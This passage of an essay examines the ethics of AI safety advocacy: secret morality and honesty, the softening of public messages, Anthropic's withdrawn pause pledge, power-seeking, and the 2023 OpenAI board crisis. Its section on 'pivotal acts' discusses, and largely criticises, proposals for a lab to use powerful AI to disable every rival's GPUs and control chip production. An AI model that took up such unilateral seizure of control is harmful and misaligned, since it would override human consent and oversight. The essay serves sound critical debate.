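
### Secret morality and its opposite

Some consequentialists think a lie can be right because it stays secret. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian philosopher, reached this conclusion with some discomfort in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argued that a general rule can be useful even though a few people do good by breaking it. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that might break under a marching army. Similarly, humanity would die out if everyone chose celibacy, yet nobody objects to the few who do, because most people will go on having children.

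Sidgwick saw that lying differs from celibacy. People still want to marry when they know celibacy is permitted, but their aversion to lying would fade if they all came to think lying was legitimate. A utilitarian who wants to lie therefore has to keep the permission to herself. Sidgwick concluded, in a published book, that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion "comparatively secret" too.

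Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, who decide what is best by one morality and teach their subjects another. Other critics, such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, think moral rules must be ones that people could accept openly. But Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that consequentialism does imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what one shouldn't do or recommend openly, and that people can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications. According to Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, they also accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to avoid secret morality in most circumstances.

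Sidgwick thought the exceptions were very rare. He wrote that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule for its own members, it usually turns out to have done so for their convenience and not for the community's good. His doctrine is especially awkward for AI safety advocates because they argue about their ethics on public forums. A legislator who learns that an advocate holds Sidgwick's view has reason to doubt everything she tells him, including her assurances of honesty, even if she never lies.

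Yudkowsky's proposal in *Meta-Honesty* is nearly the reverse of Sidgwick's. Yudkowsky had long followed what he calls the wizard's code, never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to Nazis who asked whether he was hiding Jews in the attic, and he thinks few people are quick enough with words to avoid saying "I'm fine" in ordinary conversation when they aren't. So he suggests being at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and absolutely honest about when one would lie, so that a listener who asks can work out which statements to rely on. He insists that admitting in general terms that one lies doesn't make lying acceptable. Like Bok, he thinks one should be willing to defend every exception in public.

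He tests the rule on himself by asking whether he would lie to hide a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary psychotic breakdown, if nobody knew about it. He says he would first try refusing to answer or saying something technically true, and would tell the people who depended directly on his reliability, but might ultimately conceal the robbery to protect his work. The answer is candid, but it also shows how the importance of preventing an AI catastrophe can become a reason for hiding things unrelated to AI.

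The reply *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* makes a more basic objection. People rarely have to decide whether to lie to Nazis at the door, but every time they speak they choose which true things to mention, and they tend to choose the flattering ones. Most quarrels among AI safety advocates are about this kind of choice.

### Effective or honest

Climate scientists had the same dispute earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider, an American climatologist, told *Discover* magazine that scientists are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simple, dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance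 between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both".

Critics often left out the last sentence of Schneider's remark. ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009) describes an attack in a Detroit editorial and argues that the full remark shows Schneider criticising sound-bite journalism. In 1995 the economist Julian Simon accused him of advocating exaggeration. Schneider replied in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, that Simon had quoted him partially and out of context, and that he had meant nobody gets enough time in the media to give every caveat or describe every plausible threat. DeSmog reproduces a later version of the remark that stops before the last sentence, and cites Schneider's 1996 article complaining about partial quotation. The climate scientist Judith Curry was still discussing the affair in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double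 Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (2011).

The people who cut the sentence left out the part that weakened their case, which is what they accused Schneider of doing. But even in the full remark, Schneider says that scientists have to play down their doubts, and a reader could fairly wonder which doubts he had played down himself. The bind is also less severe than he made it sound, because the honest version often takes only a few more words. Aaron Scher could have said that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance "of extinction or something about as bad", and a television audience would have understood him.

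Talking about the problem also hurt Schneider, because it gave his opponents something to quote. A scientist who left out his doubts without saying so would have avoided this. Advocates therefore have a reason not to discuss these choices in public, but if they keep quiet, they will lose the criticism that Bok's procedure depends on.

### Softening the message

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of dishonesty. Their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* describes people who think AI companies should stop trying to build AI of human-level ability or beyond, but who recommend something milder because they believe a halt is politically impossible. These people avoid saying anything extreme so that officials will take them seriously, and they are careful not to say anything false. Leahy and Alfour still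 call this lying, because they think hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie whatever the intention.

Leahy and Alfour particularly criticized responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. They thought many advocates had praised these policies far more loudly than they had stated their private belief that all such work should stop. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they held a minority view. This is their best point, since each advocate who keeps quiet makes it harder for the others to speak. They want people to be honest even when those people believe honesty makes catastrophe more likely.

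One commenter objected that this isn't what "lie" means, and that recommending a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a policy worker agreed that unstated beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was mistaken. She had once ranted similarly herself, but had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington. The follow-up essay *on lies and liars* mentions a critic who argued that leaving something out can't be lying, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. Even if the critic is right, the oath suggests that courts consider omission serious enough to forbid.

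The minimum-wage reply is right about the recommendation, but it doesn't cover what the listener comes to believe. If a minister concludes that the advocate thinks yearly reports would make AI safe, and she notices but doesn't correct him, she is deceiving him. She could avoid this by saying, "I would stop all of it if I could, but these reports are a useful step." She may be tempted not to say this because it might lose her some influence.

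Nate Soares thinks she would more often gain it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

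The evidence is encouraging but limited. Soares admits that most elected officials declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law.

Soares and a friend who helped to draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto. Soares had wanted the bill to say openly that AI threatened human extinction, while his friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares answers that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz naturally took the bill for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He says people notice such mismatches and find them "fishy". *Deep honesty* adds that capable listeners who spot a disingenuous pitch have no reason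 to mention it, so the speaker never learns what she lost by it.

Defenders of measured language answered him in the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views. But he thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't, because the listener will wonder whether the speaker takes him for an idiot. He also thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and so less likely to succeed. Another commenter said he couldn't honestly tell officials that the race "should stop", because he could imagine many ways of stopping that would make things worse. He compared such a call to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and did not get the successor they wanted.

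That last objection matters because frankness doesn't always produce a blunt slogan. Soares accepts this, and asks people to state their real concern, whatever it is, rather than a more acceptable one. Advocates fail his standard if they talk to officials only about viruses because they expect that to be better received, but not if they honestly think viruses are the main danger.

Softer messages may not work better. A campaigner at PauseAI wrote in the same discussion that he had once hoped to recruit people who opposed AI for other reasons and persuade them of the extinction risk later. He convinced the organisers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists to share PauseAI's material, but it got no response. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. He now thinks the threat of extinction should be at the front of everything the group does.

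Controlled experiments on other dangers give some support to both sides. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, found that dire messages about global warming made people more sceptical if they firmly believed the world is just, but messages that ended with possible solutions didn't. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. Neither study tested warnings about AI, so they can't settle the matter, but a blunt warning seems likely to work better with a practical proposal attached.

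Measured language can erode trust too. Bok describes how American officials and newspapers kept up a cheerful tone during the wartime influenza pandemic of 1918. As far as she can tell, President Wilson never lied about the disease, but he said almost nothing about it in public. As the deaths mounted, people stopped believing official statements. An advocate who reassures a minister today and tells him next year that everyone may die will have a similar problem.

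### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Evan Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*, published the same month as Leahy and Alfour's attack. He argued that companies would more readily promise to stop if they failed to meet stated safety conditions than agree to stop immediately. Anthropic had made such a promise in its first policy, published that September.

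In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. Its main reason was that careless rivals would otherwise set the pace.

Critics saw this as a breach of faith. A company is most tempted to skip a pause when its rivals are close behind, so a pledge that lapses in that situation provides little protection. The competition was also already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it.

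The company has a partial defence, because it announced the change and had always said it would revise the policy. Since October 2024 the policy had also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. No public evidence shows that its leaders never meant to keep the pledge, so the charge of lying is unproven. But few people read the exceptions in a company's policy. Recruits joined partly because of the pledge, advocates vouched for it to sceptics, and officials could cite it as a reason not to hurry with legislation. Giving notice doesn't release someone from a promise, and Anthropic informed these people of its decision without asking them.

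If the company's forecast is right, abandoning the pledge may still have been the better choice. The company would then have dirty hands, and it would owe something to the people who relied on the pledge. It could at least say exactly what would still make it stop. Advocates who had recommended the policy would owe the public a correction as prominent as their praise.

Anthropic could also have made a weaker promise in 2023, for example to pause whenever it had a clear lead or its main rivals agreed to do the same. That would have impressed fewer people, but the company could have kept it. Advocates who negotiate with AI companies should ask for commitments that a court or a regulator can enforce.

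## May advocates gather power in order to prevent a catastrophe?

A court or a regulator can enforce a company's promise only because it has power over the company. Advocates who want enforceable promises therefore want somebody to hold that power, and some want a share of it themselves, in a ministry, on a company's board or running a laboratory. A few go much further and propose that the first people to build a safe and very powerful AI use it to stop everyone else from building one.

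### Why refusing power can be irresponsible

Weber called power the "unavoidable means" of politics. He thought everyone active in politics seeks it, either to serve some other aim or for the prestige it brings. He therefore saw nothing wrong with a politician wanting power, as long as it served a cause and not his vanity.

Weber gives the example of the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who tried to run a colony that renounced violence towards outsiders. When the War of Independence broke out, they couldn't fight in it, even though Weber thought it was about their own ideals. Several leading Quakers had already given up their seats in the colony's assembly in 1756, during an earlier war. Other people took over the government and did the fighting. But the Quakers kept some influence. They campaigned for years against slavery, and in 1780 a legislature they no longer controlled passed the first abolition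 law by any American state. They could campaign without holding office, though they still relied on legislators to pass the law.

In *Political action*, Walzer's candidate owes it to his supporters to try to win, but only "within rational limits". Similarly, if a campaign group raises money to get an AI law passed and its staff then refuse to lobby because lobbying feels like a grab for influence, they have let down its donors.

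These are good reasons to seek some kinds of power. Walzer's candidate may lose the election, and if he wins, voters can remove him later. Walzer's argument gives much less support to seeking power that nobody could take back.

### Who gave them the right?

Walzer's fear of people who spend every day seeking power over others counts against all this. The politician takes chances with other people's safety, but "politics, after all, is his adventure. It is not always ours." An AI safety advocate who thinks she understands a danger that most people overlook is probably even more confident in her own judgement than the politicians Walzer feared.

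According to Weber, people accept someone's right to command them out of custom, out of devotion to an extraordinary leader, or because legal rules give that person authority. An official who drafts a licensing rule for AI and a minister who signs it both have legal authority. The head of a laboratory who used an AI to shut down his rivals would have no authority from law or custom, only the devotion of his own staff.

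The political theorist Dennis Thompson saw a further difficulty with dirty hands in democracies. Citizens might sometimes agree to let their leaders do something wrong, and would then share responsibility for it. But many such wrongs work only if they stay secret, and citizens can't consent to what their leaders hide from them. Secrecy also prevents them from objecting in time.

Thompson accepted that democracies can keep some secrets, because citizens can debate a general practice in advance, or learn the details later and judge them then. Voters can decide whether the police may use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. In the same way, a legislature could openly authorise surprise inspections of data centres without publishing the dates. But a laboratory couldn't get the public's consent to a plan to disable its competitors, because asking would warn those competitors.

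Advocates can answer that the companies have no mandate either. Nobody voted for OpenAI or Anthropic to build a technology that their own leaders think might kill everyone. This is a good argument for giving someone power over the companies, but it doesn't show that advocates should hold it. The case for a particular advocate has to rest on how she got the power and whether other people can see how she uses it and stop her.

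### Ngo's warning about backlash

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, called the AI safety movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, and favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thought that some of this is necessary to get anything done, but that the movement does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members care more about results, feel more urgency, and recruit mainly from an elite with similar motives.

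Outsiders can't check those motives. Since people who want power usually offer good arguments for having it, Ngo thinks it makes sense to ignore the arguments and look at who would gain. A rule that lets safety experts decide which AI models companies may release will therefore look like a grab for power even if the experts are sincere. He thought a backlash had already begun, and included criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement to speed up AI and keep it open-source. He also predicted that as control of AI became more valuable, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in.

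Ngo advised advocates to concentrate on informing the public and preventing anyone from holding too much power over AI, and to drop the idea that their job is to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who has to guarantee the outcome needs to control everyone who might spoil it. When those people resist, she worries more and tries to control them more tightly.

This advice is compatible with the ethic of responsibility, because Weber asked politicians to answer for the foreseeable results of their own actions, not to guarantee how history turns out. If Ngo is right, resistance is a foreseeable result of seeking power, and an advocate who ignores it is irresponsible in Weber's sense.

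Some readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was trying to gain more power than almost anyone in history, and that much of what he called power-seeking consisted of attempts to stop the company. Ngo answered that people already expect companies to seek power and distrust them for it. Others questioned his comparison with other movements, asking whether he was sure that the Sierra Club, the American environmental group, sought less power. He replied that he had compared AI safety only with most advocacy groups, and that such comparisons are hard. Nobody seems to have measured how much power these groups seek, so his claim about the movement is an informed impression. His prediction about how outsiders react is easier to believe, because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

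A commenter on another copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* suggested that advocates should become better at winning power struggles, while admitting that this would be uncooperative. A commenter replying to a talk that Ngo gave in 2024 and published in 2025 wanted the movement to be ready to win such struggles. He also rejected Ngo's view that advocates are on a team with the rest of humanity, and thought that human survival might require restraining open-source AI, or perhaps putting AI development in fewer hands.

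A later reviewer of the 2024 essay made a different objection, that in the United States AI safety was bound to divide the parties once the public cared about it, however cooperatively advocates behaved. That may be true, but advocates could still affect how bitter the division becomes. The reviewer conceded that there is a trade-off between getting the public's attention and getting laws passed.

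In his talk, Ngo said that people who fear AI will let small groups cause mass destruction tend to want central control, while people who fear that a few officials or companies will control AI tend to want it spread widely. He thought both fears were reasonable. He wanted regulation with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution, and argued that an agency with a simple veto over AI systems would not be enough. An advocate who asks for such an agency should therefore say who could overrule it and how the public could replace its leaders.

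### A single act to end the danger

In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas, as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people have stretched the term to cover anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years. An act that is only one of many that help doesn't count. The Arbital example that best fits the definition is an AI that copies human researchers' minds into computers, where they could spend decades or centuries working on alignment.

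In most debates, "pivotal act" now means a single decisive action, taken with powerful AI, to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. A notorious example is having an AI destroy all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI systems. People who discuss this example usually offer it to illustrate how much power such an act would need, not as a finished plan.

The case for gathering power begins with Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Even if one group builds a safe system, the argument goes, another will sooner or later build an unsafe one if left alone, so the first group must use its AI to stop the others.

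Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, attacked this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that an unsafe AI could kill everyone and that somebody will probably build one if the world lets them. But he denied that the first group would have to stop the others by itself. Before it had an AI capable of disabling its rivals, it would probably have other AIs that could do surprising things. It could show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger, and they could help bring in regulation. Critch said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured using force.

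He also thought that merely having such a plan does harm. A laboratory would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and they would work badly with outsiders and begin to suspect each other. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Employees who left would take the secret with them, and rivals would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would race harder.

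A company that tries to prevent a catastrophe by building a safe AI first could raise the overall risk if it frightens its rivals into cutting corners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the company has a 10 per cent chance of being first to build a safe AI that could stop all the others. Success would reduce the risk to 5 per cent, which lowers the total risk by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points. But if rivals cut corners in the other 90 per cent of cases and the risk rises to 22 per cent, that adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. The plan would then raise the risk by 0.3 points overall.

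If the company had a 30 per cent chance of being first, the plan would lower the risk by about 3 points instead. So the argument for the plan depends heavily on how far ahead the company is, and companies are likely to overestimate their lead. The unilateralist's curse applies too, since the group that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most overestimates its AI's safety.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, for instance with electromagnetic pulses that destroy chips without explosives, but he objected to AI companies planning this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course through separate acts, which would be harder to coordinate but would involve less extreme risks.

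Several people replied that Critch had missed why some favour a pivotal act, which is that they expect governments not to listen. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", one wrote. That is a fair complaint about appeals to humanity in general. But an AI able to destroy every rival's chips would also be very persuasive evidence to show a government. Governments can act fast when alarmed, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Critch's critics have a stronger case if the leading company would have only a few months before others caught up, because treaties take longer than that.

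Commenters on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* also disagreed about whether a single act can ever make something complicated safe. One compared AI to a nuclear power station. He said that armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but that engineers make reactors safe with many layers of protection. He asked for examples of pivotal acts in the past three billion years. An opponent replied that advanced AI is unlike anything before it, so the rarity of heroic acts in the past proves little. The opponent has a point, but if the situation is so new, nobody has any experience of such acts either, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that theirs would work.

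### The last violent deed

Weber said that believers who preach love and then call for "the last violent deed" expect that deed to abolish all violence. He compared them to the German officers who told their soldiers before every offensive in the First World War that this one would be the last and would bring victory and peace.

The pivotal act resembles the last violent deed in some ways. People who fear that an AI might take control of the world propose using an AI to take control of part of it, once, so that nobody has to fear this again. In both cases, the promise that the act will happen only once makes it easier to accept something otherwise unacceptable.

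That promise is doubtful, because destroying every GPU wouldn't stop factories from making more. The group would have to watch every chip factory in the world for as long as the danger lasted, and resist any government, including its own, that tried to take the AI away. The single act would become permanent rule over part of the world's industry. Weber warned that once a crusading leader comes to power, his followers easily turn into ordinary seekers of spoils. The people who controlled the AI thirty years later might not share the founders' reasons for using it.

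But the comparison with Weber's believers fails in some ways. Most supporters of a pivotal act never condemned all force, so they don't contradict themselves by endorsing it, as Weber's believers do. They argue from a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, as a follower of the ethic of responsibility would, so critics have to show that the forecast or the plan is wrong. They also want to stop only one technology, a far more modest goal than abolishing violence. Some pivotal acts, such as copying researchers' minds into computers, would use no violence, though a laboratory that used AI to flood the world with propaganda against its rivals would still be overpowering people without their consent.

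The comparison also fails because the officers were wrong to think their deed would be the last of its kind, while supporters of a pivotal act might be right. Every offensive left an enemy who could fight back, but an AI that could disable every rival might leave nobody able to resist. A mistake would then be much more dangerous, because if the group had misjudged its AI or its own motives, nobody outside would be strong enough to correct it.

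### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's directors had lawful power over a leading AI company, and in November 2023 they used it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board still controlled the business at the time. Its charter said its main duty was to humanity. AI safety advocates had sought influence there before. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Joe Carlsmith later worked, agreed to give OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021.

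On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

The directors had hidden the plan from Altman, almost all the staff, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company and heard only shortly before the announcement. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that they told almost nobody except their lawyers because Altman, if he had suspected anything, would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it could act.

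Toner also explained why the directors wanted Altman gone. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman didn't tell the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever gave a similar account of the secrecy in a 2025 deposition. He said he had sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. He hadn't sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

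Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. OpenAI then announced Altman's return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

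Weber thought that a leader's staff obey partly because they accept his legal right to command, but that the fear of losing money and honour ultimately holds them together. OpenAI's directors had the legal right, but the staff were loyal to Altman, and many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had acted within their powers but had not expected to destabilise the company, and they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Under the ethic of responsibility, their failure to expect the instability does not excuse them. They knew about the share sale and Microsoft's stake, and anyone who allows for average human failings would expect people to defend their money and their leader.

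Toner's defence is that a warning would have let Altman stop the board from firing him. He got his job back within days even without one, which suggests that she was right about his strength. But it also counts against the plan, because if he could have defeated the board with a few days' notice, the directors should have expected him to fight just as hard after he had lost his job.

The directors' secrecy before the vote is easier to defend than their silence afterwards. Employees and investors know that boards discuss dismissals in private, so they have in a sense accepted the practice, as Thompson's argument requires. After the vote, the directors no longer needed to surprise anyone. They may have been protecting executives who had complained to them, or following legal advice. But they were asking 770 people to accept a decision without telling them why, and Toner gave her detailed account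 six months later, too late to persuade them.

The employees' letter claimed the directors had said that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". A charity with a duty to humanity could reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But the staff were going to keep building AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have any control over them. By that Monday the directors could clearly foresee this, and letting Altman return was probably the most responsible choice they had left.

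The case doesn't fully test whether advocates should use power to prevent a catastrophe, because it isn't clear that the board was trying to prevent one. OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner's account mentions safety processes, but mostly describes a chief executive whom the board couldn't believe. The board might have won if it had had a successor ready, its evidence in order, and an explanation for the staff on the first day.

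Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate AI companies. Regulation would give power over the companies to people voters can remove. An advocate who still joins a company's board should find out beforehand who would follow the board's orders if the chief executive refused to.

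## What character do these roles demand?

Courts, boards and voters can restrain people who hold power, but they can't supervise every decision, so much depends on the character of the person deciding. Just before he contrasted his two ethics, Weber wrote that he thought a politician needs passion, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion.

### Passion, responsibility and proportion

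Weber used "passion" to mean devotion to a cause. He had no patience with intellectuals who found Germany's revolution exciting but felt no responsibility for how it turned out. Proportion is the ability to take in the facts calmly, which requires some distance from events, other people and oneself. Weber thought it was hard for one person to combine passion with cool judgement, and that only a long habit of detachment made it possible.

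For an insider at an AI company, passion means caring more about preventing a catastrophe than about the company's success. If the company's plan is to win the race safely, she may not notice when she starts to care mainly about winning. Responsibility means regarding a release her team approved as partly her own doing. A sense of proportion lets her tell the friends at the next desk that their model failed a test, and keeps her from treating every odd result as the start of a disaster.

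A passionate campaigner keeps working in years when nobody listens. She also needs responsibility, which means answering for what her supporters do with her words, and proportion, which means changing her estimate of the danger when the evidence changes. If she is disappointed when an experiment suggests that AI systems are easier to control than she feared, she has become attached to being the person who gave the warning.

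Weber called vanity the politician's daily enemy. In his view, the pursuit of power goes wrong when it stops serving the cause and becomes "purely personal self-intoxication". He named two deadly sins in politics, lack of objectivity and irresponsibility, and thought the need to be in the foreground tempts people into both. A vain politician may chase the appearance of power instead of real power, or enjoy power without any purpose. One who depends on his effect on an audience may become an actor who cares only about the impression he makes.

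For an insider, the appearance of power might be a seat on a safety committee that executives consult and then ignore, and for a campaigner, a large television audience that never writes to a legislator. Weber thought vanity was fairly harmless in scholars because it rarely spoils their research. Many AI safety advocates came to politics from research, where a colleague who wants all the credit is just annoying. In a campaign, the same person might block a good bill because a rival group drafted it.

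### Williams on reluctance

Weber's three qualities aren't enough to identify a person who will use bad means only when they are needed. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams looked for an answer in how people feel about using such means. He was mostly concerned with squalid, everyday political acts, such as making misleading statements, breaking promises, bullying, and sacrificing a worthy person's interests to an unworthy one's. He thought a politician who always refused to do such things probably couldn't achieve even the moral aims of politics. But he also thought that only people who are reluctant to do them when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they aren't.

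His main reason is that nobody has a disposition simply to get it right every time. People judge by habits of feeling, and someone who feels no reluctance to lie has lost one of the things that would make her stop and check whether the lie is necessary.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that over a career an advocate considers 100 plans to mislead someone, and only 10 are necessary. A person who finds lying easy carries out 9 of the necessary plans and 30 of the 90 unnecessary ones. A reluctant person carries out 6 of the necessary plans and 3 of the unnecessary ones. Reluctance therefore prevents 27 needless deceptions, but also 3 necessary ones. The person who finds lying easy does better only if missing a necessary deception is, on average, more than nine times as bad as committing a needless one.

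An advocate who expects extinction may say that it is a million times as bad as the lie, but hardly any lie could prevent it alone. Williams noticed that the prizes in politics are, or seem, so large that victims may find that someone has violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

Reluctance also matters in groups, because shared habits determine which objections anyone can raise. Williams repeats a remark attributed to John Maynard Keynes about an American official who kept his ear so close to the ground that he couldn't hear what an upright man said. If everyone at an AI company's planning meeting treats moral objections as naive, a worried employee will learn to present hers as a commercial risk. Her colleagues will then drop her objection once someone shows that the risk is small.

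Williams's other reason is that reluctance is the correct response even to a necessary wrong, because the victims can still justly complain. Walzer agrees, but he looks for guilt after the act, while Williams looks for disquiet before and during it. Williams's version is more useful to people who must decide whom to trust, since guilt appears only once the harm is done. Williams did not, however, want politicians to make a show of their unhappiness.

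Williams made a related point about resignation. He wrote that the argument for working from within has kept "many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures for remarkably long periods". But nobody can decide whether to resign purely by its results, because some of the results depend on other people believing that the decision wasn't a calculation. If an insider left an AI company only because she expected the headlines to help, and the public knew this, the headlines would help less. He added that resigning affects a career politician's whole life in politics, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one who stays is serving a cause or looking after a career. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging Evan Hubinger and anyone else who stays at an AI company for the sake of safety, however sincere they are.

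Williams thought it most useful to ask what kind of system attracts and promotes reluctant people. He worried about organisations where only the top jobs carry prestige, because the people who win those few jobs tend to have more ambition than judgement. An AI company that promotes whoever releases models fastest has this problem, and so does a protest movement that lets whoever makes the boldest claims speak for it.

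### Does a good politician have to suffer?

In *Dirty Hands and Suffering* (2019), Tillyris attacks what he calls the "no pain, no gain" view that a good politician must feel anguish about the wrongs he commits. He thinks this view undermines itself because decent people who suffer every time will either grow numb or leave politics for an easier life. He cites Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying that he felt torn between political leadership and living as a faithful Christian.

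Tillyris prefers Hoederer, the Communist leader in the Sartre play that gave the problem of dirty hands its name. Hoederer says calmly that he has plunged his hands into filth and blood up to the elbows. He knows the harm his choices do, but he chose politics and doesn't agonise over what it involves. Tillyris borrows the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's distinction between guilty feelings and guilty knowledge, which is an experienced person's awareness that political choices are often only between evils. He thinks a politician needs only the knowledge. The more dangerous character is Hugo, Hoederer's young comrade, who refuses to compromise with rival parties because he wants the cause to stay pure, but is quite willing to kill for it.

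The warning about Hugo applies to any movement that believes it is saving the world, since someone who is scrupulous about compromise can still be careless about people. Tillyris is less convincing about his real-life example, Winston Churchill. He says Churchill knew how morally serious it was to bomb German cities but neither anguished over it nor repented. In October 1941 Churchill even asked Harrow School to change "darker days" to "sterner days" in a song, because he thought these were the greatest days the country had lived through.

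But the bombing continued for almost three years after the emergency that might have excused it, as one would expect from Williams's argument if a leader felt no reluctance. Churchill was not always so serene. In 1943, after watching film of the raids, he asked a guest whether his own side were beasts and had taken the bombing too far. In March 1945, after the destruction of Dresden, he drafted a note questioning bombing meant to increase terror, but withdrew it when the air force objected. These doubts came late, but they were the part of his character most likely to stop the raids.

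Tillyris is right that a politician needn't suffer visibly or constantly. Someone with guilty knowledge may still be reluctant to lie, and that is enough for Williams. But Tillyris also thinks a good politician may enjoy deception, which is a problem because an advocate who delights in outwitting legislators has a reason to do it that is unrelated to AI.

### How people judge those who accept harm

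In *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing*, Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013) tested how people judge someone who would harm one person to save several. They described passengers who throw a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking. Participants thought this was the morally right choice but thought worse of the character of those who made it. This fits Williams's view that judging an act is separate from judging the person who does it.

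Everett, Faber, Savulescu and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four studies with 2,086 participants in total. They compared reactions to people who would sacrifice one person to save more and people who refused. Participants rated those who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, preferred them for a range of social roles, and entrusted them with more money in an economic game. The team also tested another part of consequentialism, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally. Participants found people with this belief less appealing as friends or spouses, but not as political leaders.

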